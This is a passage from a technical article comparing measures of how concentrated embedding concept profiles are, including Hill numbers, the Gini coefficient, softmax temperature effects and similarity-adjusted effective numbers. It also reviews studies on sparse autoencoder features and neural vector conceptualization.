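| Sum of squares | 1/n to 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | P |
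| Inverse sum of squares | 1 to n | 2.50 | 2.78 | P |
| Gini coefficient | 0 to 1 − 1/n | 0.40 | 0.48 | Q |
| Hoyer's ratio | 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.46 | P |

### One family of effective numbers

Three of these measures share a scale, because the count, the exponential of entropy and the inverse sum of squares all equal m when m concepts have equal weights and the rest have none. Ecologists call a measure with this property an effective number of species. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) gives the example of a community with a value of 32.8, which is nearly as diverse as a community of 33 completely different species in equal proportions. For a profile, these measures give the effective number of concepts.

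All three are Hill numbers. The Hill number of order q, as *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) defines it, is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)),

where the sum covers the non-zero weights. Order 0 is the count and order 2 is the inverse sum of squares. At order 1 the exponent is undefined, but as q approaches 1 the formula approaches the exponential of entropy. As q grows without limit, D_q approaches 1 divided by the largest weight, so the share of the top concept belongs to the family too.

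*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) presents the Hill number as the reciprocal of an average weight. A concept drawn at random from P has weight 0.6 with probability 0.6 and weight 0.1 with probability 0.4. The harmonic mean of this weight is 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.293 and the arithmetic mean is 0.4. Their reciprocals, 5, 3.41 and 2.5, are the Hill numbers of orders q = 0, 1 and 2. Small values affect a harmonic mean much more than an arithmetic mean, so small weights have less influence on the Hill number as q rises.

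The harmonic mean is never above the geometric mean, which is never above the arithmetic mean, so D₀ ≥ D₁ ≥ D₂, with equality only if all the non-zero weights are equal. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) illustrates the gap with a community of nine individuals, one of which is the only member of its species. That species adds 1 to the species count but only 1/81, or about 0.01, to the sum of squares.

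*BeDivFuzz* (2022), a software-testing paper that borrows the measures, describes order 1 as the effective number of typical species and order 2 as the effective number of common or dominant ones. Order 1 weights each concept in proportion to its share and in this sense favours neither rare nor common concepts.

An effective number also reflects changes in a profile's spread better than raw entropy does. If one profile has equal weights on 30 concepts and another has equal weights on only 10, the effective number falls from 30 to 10, but entropy falls only from 3.40 to 2.30, which suggests that two thirds of the spread remains. *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020) discusses paradoxes of this kind and avoids them with the replication principle, which requires that copying every type m times multiplies the diversity by m.

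Hill numbers can also be split by groups of concepts, which for a taxonomy separates uncertainty between broad topics from uncertainty within one topic. Suppose half of a profile's weight is on "vehicle" and the other half is spread evenly over four kinds of reptile. Its effective number of order 1 is 4, the product of a factor of 2 between the groups and a factor of 2 within them. The first factor is 2 because the two groups have equal weight. The second is the geometric mean of the effective numbers within the groups, 1 and 4. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that, for each positive q, only the Hill number of order q is continuous, ignores the order of the list, equals n for n equal weights, and splits in this way using the average determined by q.

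### Why P and Q change places

The measures disagree about P and Q because of P's four small weights. These are four of its five non-zero weights and contribute 75% of its entropy, but only 10% of its sum of squares. Order 2 therefore depends mainly on the concept with 60% of the weight, while orders 0 and 1 depend much more on the small weights.

| Order q | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
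| 1 | 3.41 | 2.87 |
| 1.55 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.78 |
| no limit | 1.67 | 2.50 |

The two profiles are equally sharp at an order of about 1.55, with Q sharper at lower orders and P at higher ones. *Functional zoning of biodiversity profiles* (2023) plots such curves for ecological communities and finds a similar crossing near 1.5 for two of them. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on the order, and nothing about the weights makes one order correct.

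Q also has the higher Gini coefficient, for a related reason. The coefficient increases with the average of the top-k shares, which are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 for P and 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1 for Q. P's share is larger only at k = 1, and Q has the higher average.

Comparing the top-k shares also shows when the choice of measure cannot change which of two profiles ranks as sharper. If the first profile's share is at least as large as the second's at every k, a series of transfers from larger to smaller weights turns the first into the second. Every measure that treats such transfers as a loss of sharpness then ranks the first as at least as sharp. This holds for the two "turtle" profiles in the first section, where the sharp one stays ahead until both shares reach 1. Its effective number is 1.98 at order 1 and 1.51 at order 2, compared with 4.89 and 4.78 for the diffuse one. Checking whether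 the top-k shares cross is therefore sensible before choosing a measure.

### Six requirements for a measure

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, took a more systematic approach. They tested 15 measures against six requirements, four of which go back to work on the inequality of incomes in 1920. Most of the names refer to wealth:

- **Robin Hood:** moving weight from a larger value to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers the concentration.
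- **Scaling:** multiplying all values by the same positive number changes nothing.
- **Rising tide:** adding the same positive amount to all values lowers the concentration, unless they were equal already.
- **Cloning:** joining the list to an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
- **Bill Gates:** once a value is large enough, making it larger still raises the concentration.
- **Babies:** adding a zero to the list raises the concentration.

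Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that meets the Robin Hood and scaling requirements also meets the Bill Gates requirement, and that if it meets cloning too, it also meets babies. Only the Gini coefficient met all six requirements, and Hoyer's ratio failed only cloning.

The table shows which of the measures above meet each requirement when each list is first divided by its sum. It excludes lists with a single non-zero value, which are already as concentrated as possible.

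| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hoyer's ratio | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Normalised entropy | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Entropy and its exponential | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sum of squares and its inverse | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
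| Share of the top concept | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Count of non-zero weights | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

Two entries seem to conflict with the results published by Hurley and Rickard. They report that two versions of Shannon entropy fail all six requirements, but those versions use squared or unnormalised values and keep the sign that makes entropy high for diffuse lists. They also report that the square root of the sum of squares, divided by the plain sum, fails rising tide. This appears to be an error, because when their own example changes (1, 3, 5) to (1.5, 3.5, 5.5), the measure falls from 0.657 to 0.637, as rising tide requires. They also prove that Hoyer's ratio passes, and at fixed length that ratio rises and falls with this measure.

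The Gini coefficient has since lost its special position. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, wanted to measure how far they could shrink a neural network by deleting small weights. They propose the PQ Index, which compares two ways of measuring a vector's length and corrects for the number of entries, and they prove that it meets all six requirements. For a normalised profile, its simplest version is

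1 − √(D₂/n).

This measure is 0.29 for P and 0.25 for Q, so P is sharper by this measure, but Q is sharper by the Gini coefficient. A measure can therefore meet all six requirements without settling which of the two is sharper.

### Which requirements suit concept profiles

The Robin Hood criterion says that concentration should fall when some weight moves from a heavier concept to a lighter one without reversing their order. This is close to a definition of concentration, and any general measure should satisfy it. The top share fails because it doesn't change when weight moves among the other concepts, which is acceptable if only the top concept matters. The scaling criterion, that multiplying every weight by the same positive constant should leave the measure unchanged, is met automatically once the weights are normalized to sum to one.

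A direction common to all the embedding vectors raises every cosine score by a similar amount. The Rising Tide requirement says that adding a constant to every score must lower the measured concentration, so every measure that meets it will report a more diffuse profile.

The Babies property is harder to justify. If 995 concepts with zero weight in both profiles are added to the list of five, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.9970 for P and from 0.48 to 0.9974 for Q. Hoyer's ratio rises to 0.981 and 0.978. Both profiles now look almost perfectly concentrated, and the difference between them has nearly vanished. The Hill numbers stay the same, because they depend only on concepts with nonzero weight. This makes them better for measuring how many concepts an embedding involves, whereas the Gini coefficient measures how unequally the weight is distributed over this particular list.

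The cloning criterion conflicts with the replication principle. If every concept is duplicated and shares its weight equally with its copy, the Gini coefficient stays the same but every Hill number doubles. Hurley and Rickard themselves call the criterion somewhat controversial. It suits comparisons between lists of different lengths when only the proportion of the list that holds the weight matters. Hoyer's ratio nearly meets it for long lists. Cloning P lowers the ratio from 0.53 to 0.43, but cloning a list of 768 concepts lowers any value by only about 1%.

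Neither principle deals with synonyms. If the top concept in P is "song" and someone adds "tune" as an exact synonym, the weight of 0.6 might split evenly between them. The inverse sum of squares would then rise from 2.50 to 4.55 and the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.40 to 0.27, although the embedding is the same. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists the requirement that merging two identical types should leave the diversity unchanged, which would rule this out. Plain Hill numbers violate this requirement because they treat all types as completely different.

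A version from *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* includes the similarity zᵢⱼ between each pair of types, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. At order 2 the effective number is

1 / Σᵢⱼ pᵢ zᵢⱼ pⱼ.

If "song" and "tune" have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs of different concepts have 0, the result is 2.50 again. The drawback is that someone has to supply the similarities. Cosines between concept vectors are an obvious source, but they reintroduce the distortions of cosine similarity and can be negative, which is outside the allowed range.

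### Twenty-three measures on one set of features

Many measures that disagree on invented profiles may still agree in practice. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared 23 candidate measures on the features of a sparse autoencoder for layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B. They applied the logit lens to each feature's direction, which gives one score per vocabulary token.

The candidate measures fell into three groups. Coherence measures compared the top tokens with one another, by the cosine between their embeddings or by their spelling. Concentration measures included entropy, the top-k share of positive scores, the Gini coefficient, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the ratio of the highest score to the k-th highest. The rest described the form of the tokens, such as their length, capital letters and prefixes.

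Liu and Deng then computed the rank correlation between every pair of measures. They found distinct clusters of highly correlated measures and concluded that many captured similar properties. They kept three:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Levenshtein similarity | how similarly the top ten tokens are spelled |
| Cosine similarity | how close the embeddings of the top ten tokens are |
| Top-100 entropy | how evenly the weight is spread over the top 100 tokens |

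Across the layers of Gemma-2-9B, the average strength of the correlation between these three measures was between 0.53 and 0.69. Squaring these values suggests that any two share roughly 30 to 50% of the variation in their rankings. The separate information therefore came mostly from measures of whether the top labels belong together, and one measure of concentration was enough for this purpose. Dropping any of the three let more features pass the combined test, so each one excluded some features that passed the other two.

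Some measures of concentration agree because they are algebraically related, so their agreement is not evidence about the features. On a complete profile of fixed length n, the standard deviation divided by the mean equals √(n Σ pᵢ² − 1). It therefore ranks profiles in the same order as the sum of squares, Hoyer's ratio and the simplest PQ Index. Reporting all four adds no information beyond reporting one, although their agreement would look like strong confirmation.

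Other differences come from details of the calculation. One of the features responds to cold, and its top ten tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "frozen". The raw scores fall only from 75.57 for the first token to 65.01 for the tenth, a ratio of 1.16. But the entropy uses a softmax, which gives the tenth token less than a ten-thousandth of the first token's weight. The top-100 entropy is therefore 0.08, equivalent to 1.09 tokens. One token dominates after the softmax, but all ten express a similar idea, which the entropy does not measure.

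Restricting entropy to the top k can also reverse a ranking. The top two weights in P, rescaled to sum to one, are 0.86 and 0.14, while those in Q are 0.5 and 0.5. Top-2 entropy is 0.41 for P and 0.69 for Q, so P is sharper by this measure, although Q is sharper by full entropy. Liu and Deng's top-100 entropy likewise excludes all differences beyond the hundredth token.

As a check, Llama-3-70B-Instruct classified features by whether their top five tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its labels agreed well with the combined test (average Cohen's kappa of 0.83). But the check included only features that had passed all three criteria or failed all three, so it left out the doubtful cases. The model was also given only the tokens, without their scores. The agreement supports the combined test as a guide to coherence, but cannot show that low entropy alone makes a feature meaningful.

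The study also found no natural boundary between sharp and diffuse features. All three measures varied continuously, so Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median of one chosen layer. "Sharp" therefore means sharper than the median feature in that layer.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure of concentration depends on its purpose, and an elaborate measure can add nothing to a simple one. Estrán Buyo (2017), in *WOAH*, suggested using the Gini coefficient to find words that are neither too general nor too specific, for use in designing chatbots. Each coordinate of his vectors stands for a named context, and before normalisation it is 1 if the word occurs in that context and 0 if not. All non-zero weights in a vector are therefore equal, and the Gini coefficient is exactly 1 minus the fraction of non-zero coordinates. Ranking words by Gini coefficient is thus equivalent to ranking them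 by their number of contexts, unless one compresses the vectors first.

| Question about a profile | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How many concepts share the weight, including minor ones? | exponential of entropy |
| How many concepts dominate? | inverse sum of squares |
| Is one label a fair description? | share of the top concept |
| Do the three labels that a reader sees cover most of the weight? | share of the top three |
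| How many concepts did a sparse decomposition select? | count of non-zero weights, with the reconstruction error |
| How unequal are the weights across a fixed list? | Gini coefficient |
| How many distinct ideas remain when concepts overlap? | effective number with similarities |

The top-k share is easy to understand but doesn't show how the weight is divided among the top k concepts. If ten concepts hold half the weight, as they did on average for Ranjbar and colleagues, the inverse sum of squares could be anywhere from about 4, when one of the ten has nearly all of that half, to 40, when the ten are equal. The count of nonzero weights is uninformative for profiles from a softmax, which gives every concept some weight, so the count is always n.

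For general use, the exponential of entropy and the inverse sum of squares work well together. Both are expressed as a number of concepts, and a gap between them indicates a tail of small weights. They are 3.41 and 2.50 for P, but 2.87 and 2.78 for Q, whose three concepts have fairly similar weights. Adding the top concept's share is easy and helps distinguish profiles with one dominant concept from those with several. If these measures rank two profiles differently by sharpness, one has a stronger top concept and the other has a shorter tail.

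## How normalisation and the choice of concepts change measured sharpness

Entropy and the other concentration measures need weights that are non-negative and sum to one, but few readouts produce such weights. Cosines can be negative, and a negative weight has no logarithm. Separate sigmoids give values between 0 and 1, but their sum can lie anywhere between 0 and the number of concepts. Most scores therefore need converting first, and the conversion can change the measured concentration as much as a different embedding would.

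### Five conversions of the same scores

Suppose the embedding of "turtle" has cosines of 0.6 with "reptile", 0.4 with "animal", 0.1 with "food", −0.1 with "vehicle" and −0.3 with "furniture". The most common conversion is a softmax with a temperature T,

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T).

As the textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains, a high temperature gives nearly equal weights and a low one puts most of the weight on the top score. Other options are to drop the negative scores and divide each remaining score by their sum, or to take the absolute value or square of every score and divide each result by their sum.

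The last conversion replaces each cosine with a standard score, which measures how unusual the cosine is for that concept. The score is the cosine minus the concept's average cosine over many texts, divided by the concept's standard deviation. If the averages are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 and every standard deviation is 0.1, the standard scores are 4, 1, 0, −1 and −1. Standard scores can also be negative, so they need a further conversion, which in this table means dropping the negatives. The effective number in the last column is the exponential of the entropy.

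| Conversion | reptile | animal | food | vehicle | furniture | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 4.75 |
| Softmax, T = 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Negatives dropped | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Absolute values | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 4.06 |
| Squares | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 2.94 |
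| Standard scores, negatives dropped | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.65 |

Taking absolute values or squares counts a strongly negative cosine as evidence for the concept, so "furniture" becomes the third most important concept for a turtle. This makes sense only for directions whose sign is arbitrary, such as principal axes. Standard scores lower the weight of "animal", which has a high cosine with most texts, but they depend on the sample of texts. If all the texts were about reptiles, the average cosine for "reptile" might be 0.6, the same as the turtle's, and the turtle's standard score for "reptile" would be 0.

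A common direction also affects the conversions differently. If it adds 0.5 to all five cosines, the softmax weights stay the same, but the effective number under division by the sum rises from 2.50 to 4.35. In practice, a common direction also changes the softmax weights, because it narrows the gaps between cosines. In the earlier example with vectors A and B, centring widened the gap from 0.08 to 0.785. At T = 0.1, this would raise A's softmax weight from 69% to over 99.9%.

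For sigmoid scores, dividing by the sum removes information about whether any concept applies. Scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01 give the same normalised profile as scores one tenth as large, although two concepts clearly apply in the first case and none in the second. Reporting the sum as well, which is 1.98 in the first case, helps because it is the expected number of concepts that apply if the probabilities are accurate.

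Sigmoids also need a suitable scale. A plain sigmoid maps cosines, which range from −1 to 1, to values between 0.27 and 0.73, so its outputs never get close to 0 or 1. *MuMIC* (2022), a system built on CLIP that assigns several labels to each image, therefore divides the cosines by a learned temperature, which worked best when it started at about 0.026. With the temperature fixed at 1, average precision reached at most 43.3%, far below that of the full system.

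### Why temperature matters so much

The effect of temperature follows from the formula for entropy. Adding a constant to every score does not change a softmax, so we can assume that the scores of the C concepts average 0. Let s be their standard deviation and Z the sum of the exponentials. Since ln pᵢ = sᵢ/T − ln Z, the entropy is

H = ln Z − Σ pᵢ sᵢ/T.

When s/T is small, exp(x) is close to 1 + x + x²/2. The average exponential is then about 1 + s²/(2T²), so ln Z is about ln C + s²/(2T²). The weights are about (1 + sᵢ/T)/C, so the second term is about s²/T². Together they give

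H ≈ ln C − s²/(2T²).

Schwarzenberg and colleagues used 637 concepts. The cosines between a random 300-coordinate vector and the concept vectors have a standard deviation of about 1/√300 ≈ 0.058. The following figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that concept scores are independent and roughly normal. At T = 1, the entropy for the random vector is only about 0.002 below its maximum of ln 637 ≈ 6.46, which gives 636 effective concepts. An embedding with a cosine of 1 with one concept and 0 with all the others would also have 636 effective concepts, so entropy at this temperature cannot distinguish a perfect match from noise.

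The opposite problem appears at low temperatures. For a long list of normally distributed scores, the approximation holds until the entropy it predicts reaches zero, at s/T = √(2 ln C), which is about 3.6 for 637 concepts. Beyond that point, a few of the highest scores hold most of the weight, even if they are highest by chance. At T = 0.01, s/T is 5.8. The two highest of 637 random scores typically differ by about 0.3 standard deviations, or 0.017 in cosine, but the softmax gives the first more than five times the weight of the second.

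The table compares a random vector with one that has a cosine of 0.5 with one concept and random scores on the rest:

| Temperature | Effective number, random vector | Effective number, one real match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 636 | 636 |
| 0.1 | 539 | 299 |
| 0.05 | 327 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | about 3 | 1.0 |

The two vectors are easiest to tell apart at T = 0.05, which is close to the standard deviation of the random scores. At T = 0.01 both look sharp, and anyone who saw only the random vector's profile might conclude that it represents about three concepts. Scores from real concept lists are not independent, because those of related concepts rise and fall together. The exact values will therefore differ, so it is better to measure a baseline with the actual list than to rely on the formula.

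Liu and Deng's entropies for autoencoder features, computed at T = 1, showed the same dependence on scale. Without the model's normalisation step, which rescales each feature's direction before scoring, most features had an entropy near the maximum, with a few extreme outliers. Applying the step made entropy vary smoothly enough to rank the features.

### The temperature that CLIP learns

The temperature T that an image-text model learns during training may not settle the choice of temperature, because it seems to depend partly on a limit the developers set. CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), computes the cosines between an image and a set of texts, divides them by T and applies a softmax. T starts at 0.07, and a lower limit of about 0.01 keeps training stable. In every CLIP model examined in *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual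 Multimodal Pretraining* (2024), T ended at exactly 0.01, so training seems to have pushed it down to the limit.

The learned temperature suits CLIP's training task of picking the one text that belongs to an image. This task does not require the weights to show how many concepts the image contains. For random vectors with 512 coordinates, a common size for CLIP embeddings, s is 0.044 and s/T is 4.4. That is still above 3.6, so with 637 concepts even random vectors would produce sharp profiles at CLIP's temperature.

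One model's temperature may also be wrong for another model's cosines. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) trained CLIP models at fixed temperatures of 0.07 and 0.01, and found smaller gaps between the cosines of matching and non-matching pairs at 0.01. This makes sense, since a low temperature magnifies small gaps. A gap of 0.05 makes one weight 148 times as large as another at T = 0.01, but only twice as large at T = 0.07.

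The mismatch can be even larger between different types of readout. Suppose a learned readout gives 637 random scores with a standard deviation of 2, which is plausible for scores meant for a sigmoid or softmax. At T = 1 its effective number is about 637 · e⁻² ≈ 86, while the random cosines above give 636. Even if the two methods ranked the concepts identically, the learned readout would look seven times as sharp because of its scale.

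### Longer and more detailed lists

Lengthening the list flattens a softmax profile. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if the highest and lowest of n scores differ by δ, every weight lies between

(1/n) exp(−δ/T) and (1/n) exp(δ/T).

If δ and T stay fixed while n grows, all weights must shrink towards zero. Cosines can differ by at most 2, so at T = 1 no concept on a list of 637 can have more than about 1.2% of the weight, whatever the embedding.

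Their own subject is attention inside neural networks. They trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention weights fell cleanly on the right item for sets of that size but spread out as the sets grew. The same happens to the turtle profile when one adds irrelevant concepts with a cosine of exactly 0:

| Concepts on the list | Weight of "reptile", softmax at T = 0.1 | Effective number, softmax at T = 0.1 | Effective number, negatives dropped |
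|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 4.82 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 237 | 2.50 |

Dropping negatives looks better here only because the added scores are exactly 0. If they vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.058, about half of the 995 are positive, and those add up to about 23. The scores of the three real concepts add up to only 1.1, so the weight of "reptile" falls to 2.5%. Squaring the scores reduces the weight of small ones more, but "reptile" would still have only 9%.

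A lower temperature can compensate for a longer list if the top score is clearly ahead. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of generative models, gives a bound for this. If the top score leads the second by γ, the softmax differs from a profile with all its weight on the top concept by at most

2(n − 1) exp(−γ/T).

When γ = 0.1, T must be below about 0.023 for 5 concepts and 0.011 for 637 to guarantee a difference of at most 0.1. The required temperature falls only with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Veličković and colleagues suggest adapting the temperature to keep attention sharp on large inputs. That may help a model, but it would undermine a comparison of concentration because the temperature would differ between profiles.

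Measured sharpness depends on the concept list's level of detail as well as its length. A general text about reptiles may match "reptile" alone on a short list, but match "turtle", "snake", "lizard" and "crocodile" about equally on a list of narrower concepts. The effective number of concepts then rises from 1 to 4, although the embedding is the same. Dividing the entropy by ln n does not correct for this, because it makes the same four-way split look sharper on a longer list. Four equal weights have a normalised entropy of 0.38 on a list of Wikipedia's 37 broadest categories and 0.17 on a list of the 3,467 categories two levels below. To compare levels, one can instead add the weights of the narrow concepts under each broad one and measure the concentration of the totals.

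### An effective number that allows for overlap

Lists often contain near-synonyms, or a category together with its subcategories, as in the lists that Simhi and Markovitch grew from Wikipedia. The effective number with similarities, given for order 2 in the previous section, allows for this. It belongs to a family of measures that Leinster and Cobbold proposed in 2012. For a general order q, *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* defines it as

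D = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)), with (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ pⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the similarity between concepts i and j. The quantity (Zp)ᵢ is the average similarity between concept i and a concept drawn at random from the profile. At order 1, the limit is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln (Zp)ᵢ).

Suppose "song" and "tune" each have half the weight and their similarity is 0.9. Then (Zp)ᵢ is 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.95 for both, and the effective number is 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 at every order, compared with an ordinary effective number of 2. The two effective numbers are equal if all different concepts have a similarity of 0. *Spread* (2012) notes that with similarities between 0 and 1, the result lies between 1 and n. *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025), which uses the measure to decide which group of data to split next, treats orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity as sufficient in practice.

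The method used to calculate similarities should also be reported. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) describes one option, which converts distances into similarities by z = exp(−uD). Here, D is the distance between two concepts, taken as one minus their cosine, and u sets the scale. With u = 1, two equally weighted concepts with a cosine of 0.9 count as 1.05 concepts, but two unrelated ones with a cosine of 0 count as only 1.46. With u = 10, the unrelated pair counts as 2.00, but the near-synonyms count as 1.46, and no value of u gives both 1.05 for the near-synonyms and 2.00 for the unrelated pair.

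Similarities between concepts can also come from outside the embedding, which avoids the distortions of cosine similarity. In one scheme from *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, two species have a similarity of 0.8 if they belong to the same genus, 0.5 if they belong only to the same family and 0 otherwise. A taxonomy of concepts would allow the same kind of rule. *Entropy and Diversity* suggests measuring similarity as the share of traits on which two species agree. For concepts, the properties that volunteers listed for turtles and other things could replace the traits.

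Overlap lowers the highest value a list can reach, and equal weights no longer reach it. For a pond with two very similar frog species and one newt species, the most diverse mixture is closer to a quarter of each frog species and half newts than to a third of each species. If "song" and "tune" have a similarity of 0.9 and "vehicle" has 0 with both, the maximum is about 2.05. The paper proves that this maximum is the same for every order, so dividing by it puts lists with different amounts of overlap on a common scale.

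The adjustment counts exact synonyms as one concept, but it doesn't correct the extra weight they get from the softmax. Suppose "song" and "vehicle" have equal scores, so each has half the weight. If "tune" is added as an exact synonym of "song", the softmax gives each of the three a third. The adjusted number at order 2 is then 1.8 instead of 2, because "song" and "tune" together have two thirds of the weight. Merging synonyms before the softmax avoids this.

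### Merging equivalent concepts before measuring entropy

In *CoE*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) merged concepts after collecting descriptions of image patches, rather than before a softmax. They wanted to know how many different things each channel, one unit of a layer, responds to. For each of 3,840 channels in the image classifier ResNet152, they had GPT-4o describe the 15 most relevant image patches with three short terms each. The terms' shares of the 45 form a normalised profile of the channel.

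A smaller language model then checked which terms mean the same, such as "barrier" and "fence" or "entry" and "gate". According to the paper, the check removes one term of a pair when the model answers "entailment" or "neutral". Taken literally, this rule would also merge unrelated terms, but too few terms were merged for that to have happened. Merging removed an average of 3.5 terms per channel. In the third of the network's four stages, where channels had the most terms, it removed an average of 4.4 and left 18.3 distinct terms, compared with 12.7 left in the last stage.

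Yu and colleagues report that merging terms reduced their entropy score. Combining two weights always lowers plain entropy, but they divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of remaining terms, and this ratio can rise. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have a normalised entropy of 0.95, and merging the last two raises it to 1.

This division can give the most uniform channels the same score as maximally mixed ones. If all 15 patches show the same thing, GPT-4o may give every patch the same three terms. Each term then has a third of the weight, so the normalised entropy is 1. Yu and colleagues fixed this by adding invented terms, each with a count of one, until the channel had at least 15 terms. This lowers the score in the example to about 0.70. An unnormalised effective number would have been 3 without any padding.

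In a test with 300 pairs of channels, the final score agreed with human judges about which channel was more mixed 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test supports the procedure as a whole but does not show how much merging contributed, because the judges did not compare versions with and without merging.

### A protocol for comparing profiles

These dependencies mean that an effective number has little meaning without the settings behind it. A comparison of two embeddings or two readouts should include the following steps:

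1. State the conversion from scores to weights, with its temperature and any centring or rescaling before it.
2. Fix the concept list before looking at the profiles, and use it for all methods. Report its length, its level of detail and the treatment of overlapping concepts. Repeat the measurement with near-synonyms merged.
3. Measure a random baseline with the same list and conversion.
4. Repeat the measurement over a range of temperatures.
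5. Use many embeddings and report intervals.

A vector of random numbers is the simplest baseline, but it lacks the direction that real embeddings share. Two stricter baselines are embeddings of unrelated texts and random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings. For a learned readout, a second version trained on shuffled labels shows how much sharpness training produces by itself.

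The temperatures should be multiples of the standard deviation of the baseline scores, calculated separately for each method, so that cosines and learned scores are on a comparable scale. For the random cosines above, a range from a quarter of this standard deviation to four times it would run from 0.014 to 0.23. Individual profiles should not be divided by their own standard deviations, because a strong match and random noise would then have the same spread.

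If one method is sharper over the whole range of temperatures, that conclusion does not depend on the temperature, even though the effective numbers do. Liu and Deng ran a similar check on the three cut-offs they used to select meaningful features. Making all three stricter, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, reduced the share of selected features in Gemma-2-9B from 50.5% to 10.0%. But the layers kept nearly the same order, and the rank correlation with the original result was at least 0.95.

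Effective numbers often vary widely between embeddings, so a few large values can dominate a plain average. For two embeddings with effective numbers of 2 and 200, the average is 101, but averaging the entropies and taking the exponential gives 20. If the entropies of 400 independent embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% interval for their mean is about ±0.08, which is about ±8% in the effective number. When two readouts describe the same embeddings, the interval should be computed from the differences within each embedding, which removes the variation that both readouts share. Passages from the same document are not independent, so a bootstrap should resample whole documents.

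## Are learned readouts sharper, and is sharper better?

Schwarzenberg and colleagues claimed that learned readouts give sharper profiles than cosine similarity, describing their network's profiles as "considerably less entropic". Differences in temperature, score scale or the treatment of negative values can produce such a contrast, so it matters how they compared the two methods. Even a real gain in sharpness is not an improvement if the extra weight goes to the wrong concepts.

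### Neural vector conceptualization

Their method, neural vector conceptualization (NVC), trains a network to predict a word's concepts from its word2vec vector. The labels come from the Microsoft Concept Graph, which contains 85.1 million "is a" relations. Many of these are weak, so Schwarzenberg and colleagues selected relations by the representativeness score introduced earlier. By this score, "chair" is a few thousand times more representative of "furniture" than "car" is. The score equals the probability of the pair multiplied by how many times more often the word and the concept occur together than they would by chance, so it favours pairs that are both common and closely linked.

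The cut-off was −10. The score is a product of two probabilities and cannot be negative, so −10 must refer to its logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, the product has to be at least 0.000045. The 637 concepts that remained averaged 184 instances each.

The network has three fully connected layers and one sigmoid output per concept, so "chair" can activate both "furniture" and "seat". Schwarzenberg and colleagues chose a nonlinear model because the relation between vectors and concepts may not be linear. They also argue that a network interprets the vectors much as a neural language system would.

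They tested the network on a random tenth of the data and counted a concept as present if its output was above 0.5:

| Concept | Precision | Recall | F1 | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 637, weighted by number of examples | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 9,766 |
| province | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 36 |
| choreographer | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 16 |
| composer | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 61 |
| island | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 64 |
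| artist | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 70 |
| locality | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 29 |
| location | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| dish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Schwarzenberg and colleagues suggest that concepts with precise boundaries, such as "province", are easier to learn than vague ones such as "location". They could not explain the failure on "dish", "meal" and "salad". Overlap between the labels may be the cause. If the taxonomy labels a third of similar foods as dishes, a third as meals and a third as delicacies, an accurate network gives each concept about 0.33. None reaches 0.5, so all three get an F1 of 0. Rarity alone doesn't explain the failure, since "choreographer" had fewer test examples than "dish".

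Under the table's cut-off of 0.5, "listening", a word the network had not seen in training, has no concepts, because its highest output in the plot by Schwarzenberg and colleagues is about 0.16. Its highest outputs still include sensible concepts, such as "sound", "song" and "stimulus", and Schwarzenberg and colleagues acknowledge that 0.5 may be the wrong cut-off. The plot's scale ends at 0.08 for "mafioso" and at 1 for "Berlin".

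### Testing the claim about entropy

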